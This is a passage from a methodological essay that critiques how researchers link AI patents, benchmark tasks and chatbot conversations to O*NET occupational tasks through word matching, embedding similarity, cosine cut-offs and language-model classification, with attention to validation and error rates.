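Webb's method gives a pair a higher score the more often it occurs in patents. Text search usually does the opposite and gives more weight to rare words, because they reveal more about a text's subject. The standard formula is called TF-IDF, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

weight of word t in text d = tf_{t,d} × log(N / n_t)

The term frequency tf_{t,d} is the number of times word t occurs in text d. N is the number of texts in the collection, and n_t is the number of texts that contain t.

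Suppose "system" appears in 500,000 of a million patents and "catheter" in 1,000. With base-10 logarithms, one use of "system" has a weight of about 0.3 and one use of "catheter" a weight of 3. Each shared word adds the product of its weights in the two texts to the pair's score. Before any adjustment for length, "catheter" therefore adds 9 if each text uses it once, and "system" adds about 0.09.

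Meindl and colleagues used this weighting to compare about 15 million patent abstracts with O*NET tasks. Ordinary TF-IDF would find nothing in common between "steer a car" and "drive the vehicle", so they combined it with word embeddings, which supply a similarity for every pair of words. In outline, the score is

Σ_i Σ_j a_i × s_ij × b_j

where a_i is the weight of word i in the task, b_j is the weight of word j in the patent, and s_ij is the similarity of the two words. If s_ij were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, this would be simple word matching again.

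Rare words can describe the setting of a task rather than the work itself. Meindl and colleagues warn that the O*NET task "Develop engineering specifications or cost estimates for automotive design concepts" could match a patent on cost-efficient automotive design, which involves the same industry but not cost estimation. The risk is greatest for short texts, where one or two words can determine the score.

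To reduce the weight of a task's setting, in this case cars, the method adds the text of other tasks that share the same O*NET work activity, "estimate operational costs". "Cost" and "estimate" recur across those tasks while the settings vary, so the activity gains weight relative to the setting. The method repeats the original task several times in the combined text so that it still counts most. It also removes phrases about tools, since a patent on monitoring a geothermal plant is relevant whatever controller the operator uses today.

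The average patent–task pair had a similarity of 0.020. After looking through the matches, Meindl and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.197, nine standard deviations above the average. With 15 million patents, a typical task still had about 32,000 matches, and some had more than 500,000. Nobody can read that many, so people have to judge the quality of the mapping from a few examples.

Some of the examples that Meindl and colleagues regard as good matches look doubtful. For the task of reporting research findings to scientists and the public, the five closest patents include "System and method for medical image interpretation", with a score of 0.48. The examples for visually inspecting finished products include a mobile unit for checking the characteristics of oil products. Both texts are about checking products, but the patent would probably be of little use to someone checking a table for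 scratches.

Meindl and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with word embeddings trained on patents instead of general web text. The two versions gave very similar totals for each type of technology and task, but only 35% of the individual links found with the general embeddings also appeared with the patent embeddings. They take the similar totals as a sign that the mapping is robust, which seems fair for totals. The 35% figure matters more for judging whether a particular patent bears on a particular task.

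### How shared words mislead

A word can have two senses. "Develop soil sampling grids" and a patent titled "Method for developing a power grid" would both give the pair (develop, grid), although one grid is a pattern of points in a field and the other carries electricity. The pair omits "soil sampling" and "power", the words that distinguish the two, while TF-IDF would at least give them some weight.

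Different words can also describe the same act, as happened with electronic discovery. Webb groups similar nouns but not similar verbs, so the patent on "forecasting total power demand" would not match the task "predict power demand". Such misses are harder to notice than false matches, which appear in the results, where somebody may question them. A task whose match was missed looks like one that AI doesn't affect.

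Grouping nouns into categories can create both correct and false matches. As Meindl and colleagues describe it, Webb's categories turn both "diagnose disease" and "diagnose condition" into "diagnose state", which correctly connects a medical patent to a doctor's task. But a machine's condition may be a state too, and then patents on detecting disease would raise the score of a mechanic who diagnoses the condition of an engine. Narrower categories might remove this false match, but they would also remove good ones, such as the match between a patent on "counting mammals" and the task "count animals". Webb got similar overall results at levels 2, 4 and 5, which suggests that the errors partly cancel out across an occupation but doesn't show which individual matches are right.

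Another error is to confuse the tool with the thing it works on. Suppose a patent is titled "Method for cleaning a robot". The matching method would extract the verb "clean" and the object "robot" and count this as something robots can do, even though the robot is what gets cleaned. If nouns are grouped into broad categories, the patent could match a worker's task of cleaning machinery. This error may not be rare, because Webb lists "robot" among the objects of three of the most common verbs in robot patents, "control", "move" and "walk". Many of those inventions probably help people or computers control a robot, so they are weak evidence of whether a robot could replace someone who controls other machines.

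Finally, common phrases score higher than rare ones, regardless of how hard or valuable the tasks they describe are. "Analyze data" scores 0.469 in the agriculture example. If a single patent in 2017 had described a system that translated old manuscripts perfectly, and no other title had paired "translate" with a similar noun, that pair would have scored about 0.012, and the 80% cut-off would probably have reduced it to zero. Webb also tried scoring each pair by the inverse of its rank, so that the most common pair gets 1 and the hundredth gets 1/100. The results were similar, but this version also gives common pairs higher scores.

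Frequency is also a doubtful guide to ability because a high patent count can have different causes. Inventors may file many patents on a problem because AI handles it well and the market is large, or because no solution has worked properly and they are still trying.

### What word matching does well

The main advantage of matching by shared words is that a sceptical reader can check it. If a score from Webb's method looks wrong, the reader can list the patent titles behind it and find the word responsible. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the method as much less of a "black box" than other ways of comparing texts, though they note that verb–noun pairs can miss context. Webb suggests that embeddings might have caught the electronic discovery patents, but expects they would make the method less transparent.

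Word matching is also repeatable. Two researchers using the same patents, parser and version of WordNet should get the same scores, and either can change one choice to see how the scores change. Once the code is written, covering every occupation takes little more work than covering one. Remus and Levy's interviews gave a richer account of legal work, but repeating them for 900 other occupations would take years.

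These advantages make word matching useful for a first search and for comparing large groups of occupations. For an individual task, someone should read the titles behind the highest-scoring pairs before relying on the link. It is just as important to check the zeros. A zero may mean that no inventor was working on the task, that the inventors used a different verb, that their titles had no verb, or that the pair was too rare to meet the cut-off. A few searches for synonyms in the patent database will often show which explanation is right.

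## Matching by embeddings

Embeddings can link texts that have no words in common, which counting shared words can't do. But a reader can't trace a link to a particular word, because the score comes from hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. Two indices, the AI Impact measure and the AI Occupational Capability Index, use embeddings to estimate how much AI could affect US occupations. Both treat a close match as a sign that AI can affect a task, so their estimates depend on what makes a match close.

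### From a sentence to a score

A sentence-embedding model splits a text into words and parts of words and gives each piece a list of numbers that depends on the text around it. "Bank" therefore gets different numbers in "data bank" and "bank loan", while simple word matching treats the two uses as the same. The model then combines these lists into one embedding for the whole text.

The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

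cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b is found by multiplying the lists a and b position by position and adding the products. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. The cosine similarity, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and a task's embedding were (4, 3). A patent at (3, 4) would have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 to the task, and a patent at (−3, 4) would have a similarity of 0. A patent at (8, 6) would have a similarity of 1, because it has the same direction as the task and cosine similarity ignores length.

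What puts two texts in the same direction is the model's training. A typical training step takes a question q, its real answer a⁺ and a batch of answers to other questions, and adjusts the model to reduce

−log [ exp(cos(q, a⁺)/τ) / Σ_i exp(cos(q, a_i)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every answer in the batch, including the right one. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how much a small difference in cosine similarity counts. Most of the wrong answers are about other subjects, so a model can usually pick the right one by recognising the subject. It learns less about telling a good answer about boilers from a bad one, because the two rarely appear in the same batch.

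Matching by embeddings is often enough when both texts are of the same kind. Nestoriak and Oh, in *Classifying Job Tasks Using a Sentence-Transformer Model*, matched tasks from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey to O*NET tasks, using the job titles as well as the task texts. They reviewed 230 matches by hand and estimated the match quality at 84.7%. Both texts in each match were short descriptions of work. Patents and benchmark descriptions differ from these in purpose and vocabulary, so there is little reason to expect the same accuracy when matching them to tasks.

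### When the subject outweighs the action

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, use a simple formula to explain how a shared topic can dominate the score. Suppose an embedding had two separate parts, c for the thing a researcher wants to measure and z for everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine of texts i and j would then be

(c_i · c_j + z_i · z_j) / ( √(‖c_i‖² + ‖z_i‖²) × √(‖c_j‖² + ‖z_j‖²) )

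If one part of an embedding, z, is much larger than another part, c, the cosine similarity mostly reflects z. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, with z representing the subject and c the action. Instructions to give a drug and to withhold it might have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, although the actions are opposites. Real embeddings mix the two parts across the same numbers, which makes the problem harder to correct.

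Embedding models can give high similarity scores to sentences with opposite meanings. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a software check that compares an instruction with its rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. When "withhold the study drug" was changed to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, the cosine was 0.96 and the check raised no alarm. It missed all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, including changes to quantities and from "must" to "should". In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two almost identical sentences about grant funding had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings fail a simple negation test.

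When Frias compared reversed instructions with faithful rewrites as they naturally occur, the reversal's embedding was usually closer to the original's. This does not mean that embeddings contain no information about negation, because the reversals also shared far more words with the original. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but rewrite it faithfully by changing most of the words. Frias found that reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full rewrites about 6%.

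Frias then wrote test pairs with equal word overlap for reversals and faithful versions, and measured the chance that a faithful version scores higher than a reversal. Guessing would give 0.5. The two strongest of nine model configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90 on the most direct comparison, but the configuration used in the real software check was still close to 0.5. The test had only 80 pairs, but it suggests that reversals do affect the similarity scores good models produce, and that differences in wording usually affect them much more.

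Embeddings can place a statement close to its negation, which matters most for AI evaluations when a text reports a failure or a refusal. "The model could not plan a multi-step experiment" and "the model planned a multi-step experiment" would probably match the same laboratory task almost equally well. Similarly, a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests could match the dangerous task itself. Anyone who embeds statements from evaluation reports should first separate the successes from the failures.

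### Numbers, difficulty and roles

Embeddings also represent quantities poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models put the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models did somewhat better, at 56%, and the best reached 74% with one number format. But scores for four-digit numbers were at chance.

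Difficulty is a related problem because the text often doesn't mention it. Someone might describe both a primary-school arithmetic test and a set of olympiad problems as "mathematical word problems", and even a perfect embedding can't recover a difference that neither description contains. If the difference appears only as a number, such as a time limit of two minutes rather than two days, the results on numeracy suggest that the similarity score may barely change.

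The third weakness, in recognizing who does what to whom, became well known through two 2019 test sets, PAWS and HANS. PAWS contains pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. Frias recounts that models failed on such pairs until researchers trained them on similar ones. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", though it contains all the same words.

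*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) describes a direct test of whether a model represents roles. It compares the sentence "the lawyer saved the author" with two variants. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the meaning but changes the grammar, while "the author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but swaps the roles. If a model represents roles well, the first variant should be closer to the original. Someone linking patents to tasks could run the same test on "a robot cleans the machine" and "a worker cleans the robot", the kind of pair that also misleads word matching.

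### Shared words and short texts

Embeddings reduce the dependence on shared words but don't remove it. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that, among pairs of word uses with the same meaning, cosine similarity was about 0.06 higher when both uses had the same word form and about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency.

More recent evidence comes from dense retrievers, embedding models used to find documents that answer a question. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and checked which one the retrievers scored higher. The retrievers preferred a document that spelled a name exactly as the question did, even when the other document gave the same facts about the same person. They also preferred documents that were short, repeated the name, or had the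 relevant sentence at the beginning. A follow-up, *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026), calls these the literal, brevity, repetition and position biases.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases in one test. One document repeated the name from the question but didn't contain the answer, while the other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in 0.4% to 8.0% of cases.

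Few real documents are as awkward as these, and a model trained for search may behave differently from one trained to compare sentences. Still, benchmark descriptions vary a good deal in length, and a one-line description that repeats "contract" could outscore a full page on which a single sentence describes the actual negotiation exercise. Longer texts can also score higher. The whole patent abstracts mentioned earlier almost always outscored their single sentences, perhaps because a single sentence often leaves out what the invention is for. Summarising all the capability texts to a similar length and format before embedding them would therefore be sensible.

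As a further control, Li and colleagues suggest rewriting a text to keep its topic but remove the feature of interest, then subtracting the new similarity score from the original. For a patent, that could mean keeping "radiotherapy" and "treatment plans" but removing what the invention does with them. If the patent's similarity to a task hardly falls, the two were matched mainly because they share a topic.

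### The AI Impact measure

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, the published version of their patent study, compare 24,758 AI patents with 17,879 O*NET tasks. They use the embedding model Sentence-T5-XL, which learned from 2 billion question–answer pairs from online forums and then from sentence pairs that people had labelled. Each task t gets the score of its closest patent:

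α_t = max_p cos(v_t, v_p)

v_t and v_p are the embeddings of task t and patent p. A task counts as affected if its score α_t is above the 90th percentile across all tasks. An occupation's AI Impact is its share of affected tasks. Cardiovascular technologists have the highest AI Impact, 0.64, with 16 of their 25 tasks affected.

Whatever the patents contain, about 10% of tasks, or roughly 1,788, will be above the 90th percentile. The method would have flagged about as many tasks if the researchers had used 24,758 patents for kitchen appliances. The paper's formula takes the percentile over the tasks of all occupations together, so the share of flagged tasks in an individual occupation can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare occupations, but not to estimate how much of the work in the economy AI affects.

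Septiandri and colleagues say they chose the 90th percentile because an earlier study had suggested it and because 55% of occupations would have had no affected tasks at the 95th. Avoiding so many zeros helps to produce a useful ranking, but it is not evidence that the matches above the threshold are correct. They nevertheless write that patents have automated 45% of the tasks of industrial truck and tractor operators. The calculation shows only that 45% of those tasks had a best match among the closest tenth.

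The same applies to a task without a match. Every task has a closest patent, and "no match" means only that the similarity between the two fell outside the top 10%. Septiandri and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AI probably can't automate a hearing aid specialist's task of counselling patients and families, noting that no patent matched it.

Their list of the best match for each of the 20 most affected occupations lets readers judge some of the links. Three of them are:

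| Occupation | Task | Closest patent | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing scientists | Correct images for distortions such as ground vegetation | Treating a plantation, based on image recognition | 0.8413 |
| Computer-controlled machine tool operators | Change machine programs and enter new specifications | Recording network configuration changes in a blockchain ledger | 0.8370 |
| Neurologists | Interpret brain scans, such as PET scans | A system for locating things quantitatively in PET | 0.8352 |

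The PET patent looks relevant to a neurologist's work. The blockchain patent seems to have little to offer someone who operates a lathe, beyond the idea of changing settings on a computer, yet it has the higher score. That score is also the highest for any of the occupation's 27 tasks, 11 of which count as affected. In the remote sensing example, the scientist wants to remove vegetation from the image, but the patent is for finding it. The difference between 0.8370 and 0.8352 is too small to mean much, so the scores barely distinguish a doubtful link from a good one.

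Two of the researchers judged the relevance of 100 randomly chosen pairs and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, not the share of correct matches. Two people who agreed that most of the pairs were irrelevant could also have a kappa of 0.84.

The ranking also places proofreaders among the 20 least affected occupations, along with butchers and short-order cooks, which is surprising because language models now correct text well. This is probably partly because the patents end in 2022, and it may also be because inventors don't describe their systems in the language of a proofreader's task list. Medical transcriptionists, who also work with text, are among the 20 most affected.

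A single task can also change an occupation's rank. Orthodontists rank seventh because five of their only ten tasks are above the line. If one of the five had scored slightly lower, they would have tied with the occupation in 20th place. Changing which patents are used can have a larger effect. When Septiandri and colleagues added patents from China, Japan and South Korea, the new scores correlated at 0.93 with the old ones. But dredge operators, who ranked second from the bottom with US patents alone, were among the occupations that became potentially affected.

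### Its case against word matching

Septiandri and colleagues argue that word matching produces both false matches and false zeros. Their example of false matches is elevator installers, whom Webb's method ranks among the occupations most exposed to AI. The AI Impact measure flags only one of the installers' 20 tasks, locating faults in brakes, motors and switches. This seems an improvement, since most of the other tasks involve fitting rails, cables and doors.

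Their examples of false zeros are less convincing. They take three tasks of precision agriculture technicians whose word pairs scored zero in Webb's table and show that embeddings match each one to a patent. For keeping records of farm data, the closest patent is for predicting soil and plant conditions (similarity 0.790). For installing and maintaining sensors and guidance systems, it is for checking a vehicle's satellite position against its other sensors (0.817). Both patents share a subject with the task, but neither seems to cover the work itself, so Webb's zeros may be more accurate here.

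They also repeated Webb's historical tests by applying their method to robot and software patents and comparing the scores with US census data from 1980 to 2010. For robots, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with a 9% fall in employment and a 4% fall in wages. For software, the falls were 10% and 7%.

The robot result for employment depends on which controls are included. The supplement reports five versions of the analysis. In the three without controls for education, occupations more exposed to robots gained about 18% in employment. Controlling for education turned this into a small fall that could have been chance, and only the version that also controls for wages gives the 9% fall. There are good reasons to control for education and wages, but a reader who sees only the 9% might think the pattern was visible in the raw data. The software estimates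 were negative in all five versions, although two were small enough to be chance. For both robots and software, adding the exposure score to the other variables raised the explained share of the variation in employment by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Webb's estimates were generally larger, so Septiandri and colleagues conclude that word matching overestimates the impact. But a smaller estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, and the census data can't show which patents belong with which tasks.

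The study also uses similarity to measure both automation and augmentation, meaning that the technology makes workers more useful. A patent counts towards automation if it resembles a task and towards augmentation if it resembles one of the detailed job titles in a census index. A patent on forecasting solar power matches both the job title "solar thermal installer" and the task of simulating how well a solar installation will perform, but neither match indicates whether installers will gain or lose work. Li and colleagues warn against naming a cosine similarity after a social concept in this way without testing whether it measures that concept.

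### The AI Occupational Capability Index

Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada (2025), in *AI-OCI*, use a list of AI abilities instead of patents. Their index takes six steps:

1. Ask chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to describe what current AI can do, and remove near-duplicates. This leaves 338 abilities.
2. Embed the abilities and about 19,000 O*NET tasks with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which represents each text by 3,072 numbers.
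3. Sort the abilities into 48 clusters of similar ones.
4. Join the descriptions in each cluster into one text, embed it, and assign each task to the cluster with the closest embedding.
5. Give the task the highest cosine it has with any single ability in that cluster.
6. Average these scores over the occupation's tasks.

Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada use the clusters to save computing time and to avoid matches based on incidental words. But if a task's closest ability is in another cluster, the method never finds it.

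They present the result as the percentage of an occupation that AI can perform or enhance, so an average cosine of 0.40 becomes 40%. Nothing in the six steps supports this reading. If every task in a job had a best match of 0.40, AI might be able to do all of them or none. A different embedding model would also give different percentages for the same job and the same AI.

Averaging without a cut-off can also give the same score to occupations with very different matches. Suppose every task in one occupation has a vague match of 0.35. In a second occupation, half the tasks have a close match of 0.60 and the others have almost none, at 0.10. Both get 35%, although the second seems much more likely to contain work that AI can do.

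The list of abilities is also a weak point, because it comes from what chatbots wrote about AI and the method doesn't test any of the abilities. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada acknowledge that the list favours text-based work and underrepresents robotics and perception. Architects, market researchers and graphic designers rank highest, and tire builders and meat packers rank lowest. That order may be broadly right, but a list of office skills would rank office jobs first even if AI did them badly.

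### A validation that was partly a selection

To validate the index, Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada compare it with earlier ones. The main comparison is with AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), in which Felten, Raj and Seamans relate AI applications to the abilities that jobs require. The correlations across occupations are:

| Earlier index | Correlation with the AI Occupational Capability Index |
|---|---|
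| GPT-4's ratings of how exposed tasks are to language models | 0.64 |
| AIOE | 0.62 |
| Webb's AI score | 0.22 |
| GENOE, from surveys answered by a language model | −0.09 to −0.19 |
| Webb's robot score | −0.43 |
| Frey and Osborne's automation risk | −0.50 |

The index's correlation with AIOE isn't independent evidence of its accuracy. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada tried several embedding models and selected one partly because its scores had the highest correlation with AIOE, 0.70 at that stage. They then reported the index's correlation with AIOE as a sign of its accuracy, but selecting the model this way favoured a high correlation whether or not the index was accurate.

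Any of the models might well have shown some agreement with AIOE, but selecting the model for that agreement makes it look stronger than it is. How much stronger depends on how much the models differed, and the paper doesn't give the other models' correlations. The agreement with GPT-4's ratings is somewhat better evidence, because the researchers don't mention using those ratings to select the model. But if the ratings are related to AIOE, selecting for agreement with AIOE would also have raised the correlation with the ratings.

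Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada treat the low and negative correlations differently, as signs that the other indices rely on outdated assumptions, indirect evidence such as patents, or subjective judgements. This is plausible for Frey and Osborne, who wrote before large language models, but less so for GENOE, which dates from 2024 and draws on GPT models. If agreement supports the new index and disagreement discredits the others, no result could have counted against the new index. It would be fairer to choose the embedding model using a sample of links that people had checked, and to use AIOE only at the end.

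### Relative and absolute cut-offs

Most users need to decide which pairs count as links. They can accept every pair above a fixed cosine similarity, such as 0.80 (an absolute cut-off), or a fixed share of the highest-scoring pairs, such as the top 10% (a relative cut-off).

An absolute cut-off is a problem because a cosine has no standard meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, demonstrate this for simple recommendation models, which multiply a user's embedding by a film's to predict how much the user will like it. If the user is at (1, 1) and two films are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 2 and 0, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the user's second number by 10 and dividing the films' second numbers by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.98. Both sets of embeddings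 fit the data equally well, so the data don't determine whether the films are similar.

Models trained directly on cosines, as in the formula given earlier, don't have this freedom, but their scores still aren't comparable across models. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six common models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The models ranked the pairs in much the same order as people did, but pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 with one model and 0.19 with another. A cut-off of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the pairs, depending on the model. Similarly, *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) treats 0.71 as a strong match with one model and requires about 0.92 with another.

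The training temperature τ helps to explain the differences. With τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.05 in cosine multiplies the right answer's weight by e⁵, or about 148. Tiny differences are therefore enough to meet the training objective, and most scores can stay crowded together. With τ = 0.1, the same lead multiplies the weight by only 1.6, so the scores have to spread out. Tacheny gives E5 as an example of training at 0.01, and 82.6% of its scores were at least 0.8. Tacheny didn't test Sentence-T5, but Septiandri and colleagues report the same temperature for it, so its scores may be crowded too. That would fit the best matches for the 20 most affected occupations, which all lie between 0.82 and 0.89.

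A relative cut-off avoids this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. In exchange, it gives up any information about the total:

| Change | Cut-off at 0.80 | Cut-off at the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A new embedding model gives every pair a higher score | More tasks flagged | Still 10% |
| Inventors file thousands of new patents | More tasks flagged, or the same number | Still 10% |
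| Someone swaps the AI patents for irrelevant ones | Probably fewer tasks flagged | Still 10% |

The second row is a problem for both rules when each task is scored only by its best match. More patents give every task more chances of a high score, so the number of tasks above an absolute cut-off can rise even if the new patents are no more relevant than the old ones. With a relative cut-off recalculated each year, one task can enter the top 10% only if another leaves, so the measure can't show an increase in how much work AI affects overall.

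Tacheny proposes using an increasing curve to convert each model's cosines to the scale of human ratings, which leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. Of the pairs that scored above 0.8 after conversion, people had rated 79% to 86% at 0.8 or higher, depending on the model and curve. Before conversion, the range was 29% to 73%. The new scale depends on the question the raters answered, and it shifted on two datasets with different rating instructions. Someone linking patents to tasks should therefore ask raters whether the patent describes a way of doing the task, because ratings of general similarity would only improve the calibration for general similarity.

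Even a carefully chosen cut-off may not work on new texts. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap on one set of texts, then tested it unchanged on two others. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on one set and 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session. Guessing would give 50%. A cut-off that works for patent abstracts therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on benchmark descriptions or with a different embedding model.

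## Assigning links with a language model and checking them by hand

A cosine cut-off applies one threshold to every pair of texts, regardless of why they are similar. A language model can instead answer a question about the pair, such as whether a benchmark exercise involves the work in a task description. The researcher can tell it to ignore a shared industry, to treat a refusal differently from a success, or to answer "none of these". For these reasons, many recent studies use a language model to choose the final link.

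Having a language model judge every possible pair is impractical. The Open Source Economic Index starts from 789,768 work-related chats, and comparing each with O*NET's 18,838 task statements would take nearly 15 billion judgements. Researchers therefore narrow the options before the model chooses, so it can only find links among those that remain.

### Choosing from an embedding shortlist

Somerstep and colleagues built their index from WildChat, a public collection of about 3.2 million exchanges between users and versions of ChatGPT. After removing duplicates and chats in other languages, they asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whether each request related to work. It kept 47% of them. Each remaining chat then went through three steps:

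1. gpt-oss-120b summarises the user's request as a plain command of at most three sentences.
2. A small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, finds the three O*NET tasks closest to the summary.
3. GPT-4o-mini reads the summary and the three tasks, and keeps any task where "the core skill or activity overlaps".

Summarizing a chat makes it read more like a task statement but can lose detail. In one of the paper's examples, a user lists a patient's conditions and ECG readings in medical shorthand and asks for the main risk factor. The summary describes a question about heart attacks in elderly patients with diabetes and high blood pressure. It omits the ECG readings, which were a sign that the user may have been a clinician.

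The final filter can reject a task but can't add one. If the right task is the fourth closest, the method never finds it.

GPT-4o-mini kept all three tasks for 416,611 chats, two for 169,835, one for 81,934 and none for the other 121,388. In total, it kept about 1.67 million of the 2.37 million proposed links, or 71%. Either the closest three tasks are usually right or the filter is lenient, and "overlaps" does sound like an easy standard to meet. One odd result suggests that the filter accepts weak links. The index shows more AI use in protective services, which include police officers and security guards, than Anthropic's index does. Somerstep and colleagues explain that the group's tasks include translation. A student's request to translate a letter may therefore be counted as AI use in policing.

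Somerstep and colleagues checked the embedding model by correlating the distance between two O*NET entries' embeddings with the number of steps between the entries in O*NET's hierarchy. The correlations were all weak, at 0.25 for the model they used, 0.31 for a larger version and 0.20 for the embedding model that Anthropic had used. More importantly, the calculation includes no chats, so it doesn't measure how often a chat is linked to the right task. The paper's main text reports no hand check of the finished links.

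### Searching down a tree of tasks

Anthropic's model, Claude, matches conversations to tasks by searching down a tree, as Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* The comparison of embedding models above could give the impression that Anthropic matches them by embedding, but Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that it doesn't.

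The method uses embeddings only to build the tree. An embedding model sorts the O*NET tasks into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader tasks for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, and assigns every O*NET task to one of the broader ones. It receives the broader tasks in random order so that their position doesn't influence the choice. Repeating this produces a tree with 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and the 19,530 O*NET tasks at the bottom.

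To match a conversation to a task, one version of Claude first decides whether the conversation relates to an occupation. Claude then picks one of the 12 top-level tasks, one of the tasks beneath it, and finally an O*NET task. On average it reads about 93 options (12, then 40, then 41) instead of 19,530. Handa and colleagues needed this tree of tasks because the full list didn't fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Some newer models could fit the whole list, but reading it for each of a million conversations would be expensive.

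The search can't correct a wrong choice of branch. Suppose someone wants help with a museum's budget. One top-level branch covers creating and preserving art and culture, and another covers business management and finance. If Claude chooses the art and culture branch and the best task is under finance, the search can no longer reach that task.

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand. They judged the assignment acceptable for 95.3% at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of O*NET tasks. With 150 examples, the last figure is consistent with a true rate between about 80% and 91%. An acceptable task may also not be the best match in the tree. The paper acknowledges that the conversations may differ from ordinary ones because they came from users who had submitted feedback.

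A good average can also hide errors in rare tasks. In the January 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic counted over 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. A random check of 150 conversations would include about 36 from those ten tasks, leaving 114 for the other 3,000 or so. Anyone relying on the link for a particular uncommon task would have to check that task separately.

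Even a correct link doesn't identify the user's job. Handa and colleagues point out that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals. After the screening step, 23% of the conversations still had nothing to do with work, but most of that 23% resembled some occupation's tasks closely enough to be counted.

### Giving the model the whole list

If the categories are broad, the whole list fits into one prompt. Wang and colleagues used this approach to find out which kinds of work benchmarks for AI agents cover. The 43 benchmarks they studied contain 72,342 tasks. Many of the larger benchmarks contain many similar tasks, so they drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks to map.

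GPT-5 received each task's instructions and two lists of categories based on O*NET. The "domain" list contains 23 job families, such as legal work, with occupations and tasks beneath them. The "skill" list consists of O*NET's 41 general work activities, grouped under broader headings. GPT-5 had to return every entry that applied. It gave at least one valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and at least one valid skill for 95.5%.

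Wang and colleagues define coverage as

coverage = (number of different paths with at least one benchmark task) / (number of paths in the taxonomy)

where a path is a route from the top of a list down to a specific category. Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills. These percentages correspond exactly to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 activities, so the calculation seems to count only those broad categories. One exercise in checking a contract clause would then cover the whole legal family. The 85.4% doesn't mean that benchmarks test 85.4% of what workers do, and Wang and colleagues themselves warn that many benchmarks use simplified versions of work tasks.

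Most of the links are to the computer and mathematical occupational family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management has 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of its work is digital. Architecture and engineering has 0.7%, although they estimate that 71% of its work is digital. The most common work activities are "getting information" and "working with computers", while few links are to activities that involve interacting with other people.

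The job families probably do lean towards computing, since eight of the 43 benchmarks are about software engineering. The lean in the activities may partly come from the method. An agent does almost every digital exercise on a computer, so a model asked to return every relevant activity can add "working with computers" to nearly all of them, whether the work is accounting or booking a flight. The sampling also affects the percentages. WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, contributes 300 of its 16,833 tasks, while the programming benchmark ColBench contributes 860 of 20,020.

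### What the check of 90 examples measured

Wang and colleagues drew 90 examples at random and had two people grade GPT-5's mappings as fully correct, fully wrong, incomplete, or containing extra categories. They report 90.9% agreement between the people and the model for domains and 89.3% for skills.

If we treat each figure as a share p of n = 90 independent examples, its 95% margin of error is about

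1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is 5.9 percentage points for domains and 6.4 for skills, so the true agreement could be from about 85% to 97% for domains and from 83% to 96% for skills. Halving the margin would take four times as many examples. With only about two examples per benchmark, the check also can't show whether the mapping of any one benchmark is reliable.

The paper's appendix describes the check differently, with 20 examples from each benchmark, three graduate students as raters, and agreement of 92% and 93%. That would be roughly 850 examples, which would shrink the margin of error to about 2 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Both accounts put agreement at around 90%, so the discrepancy affects how precise we take the estimate to be more than it affects the estimate itself.

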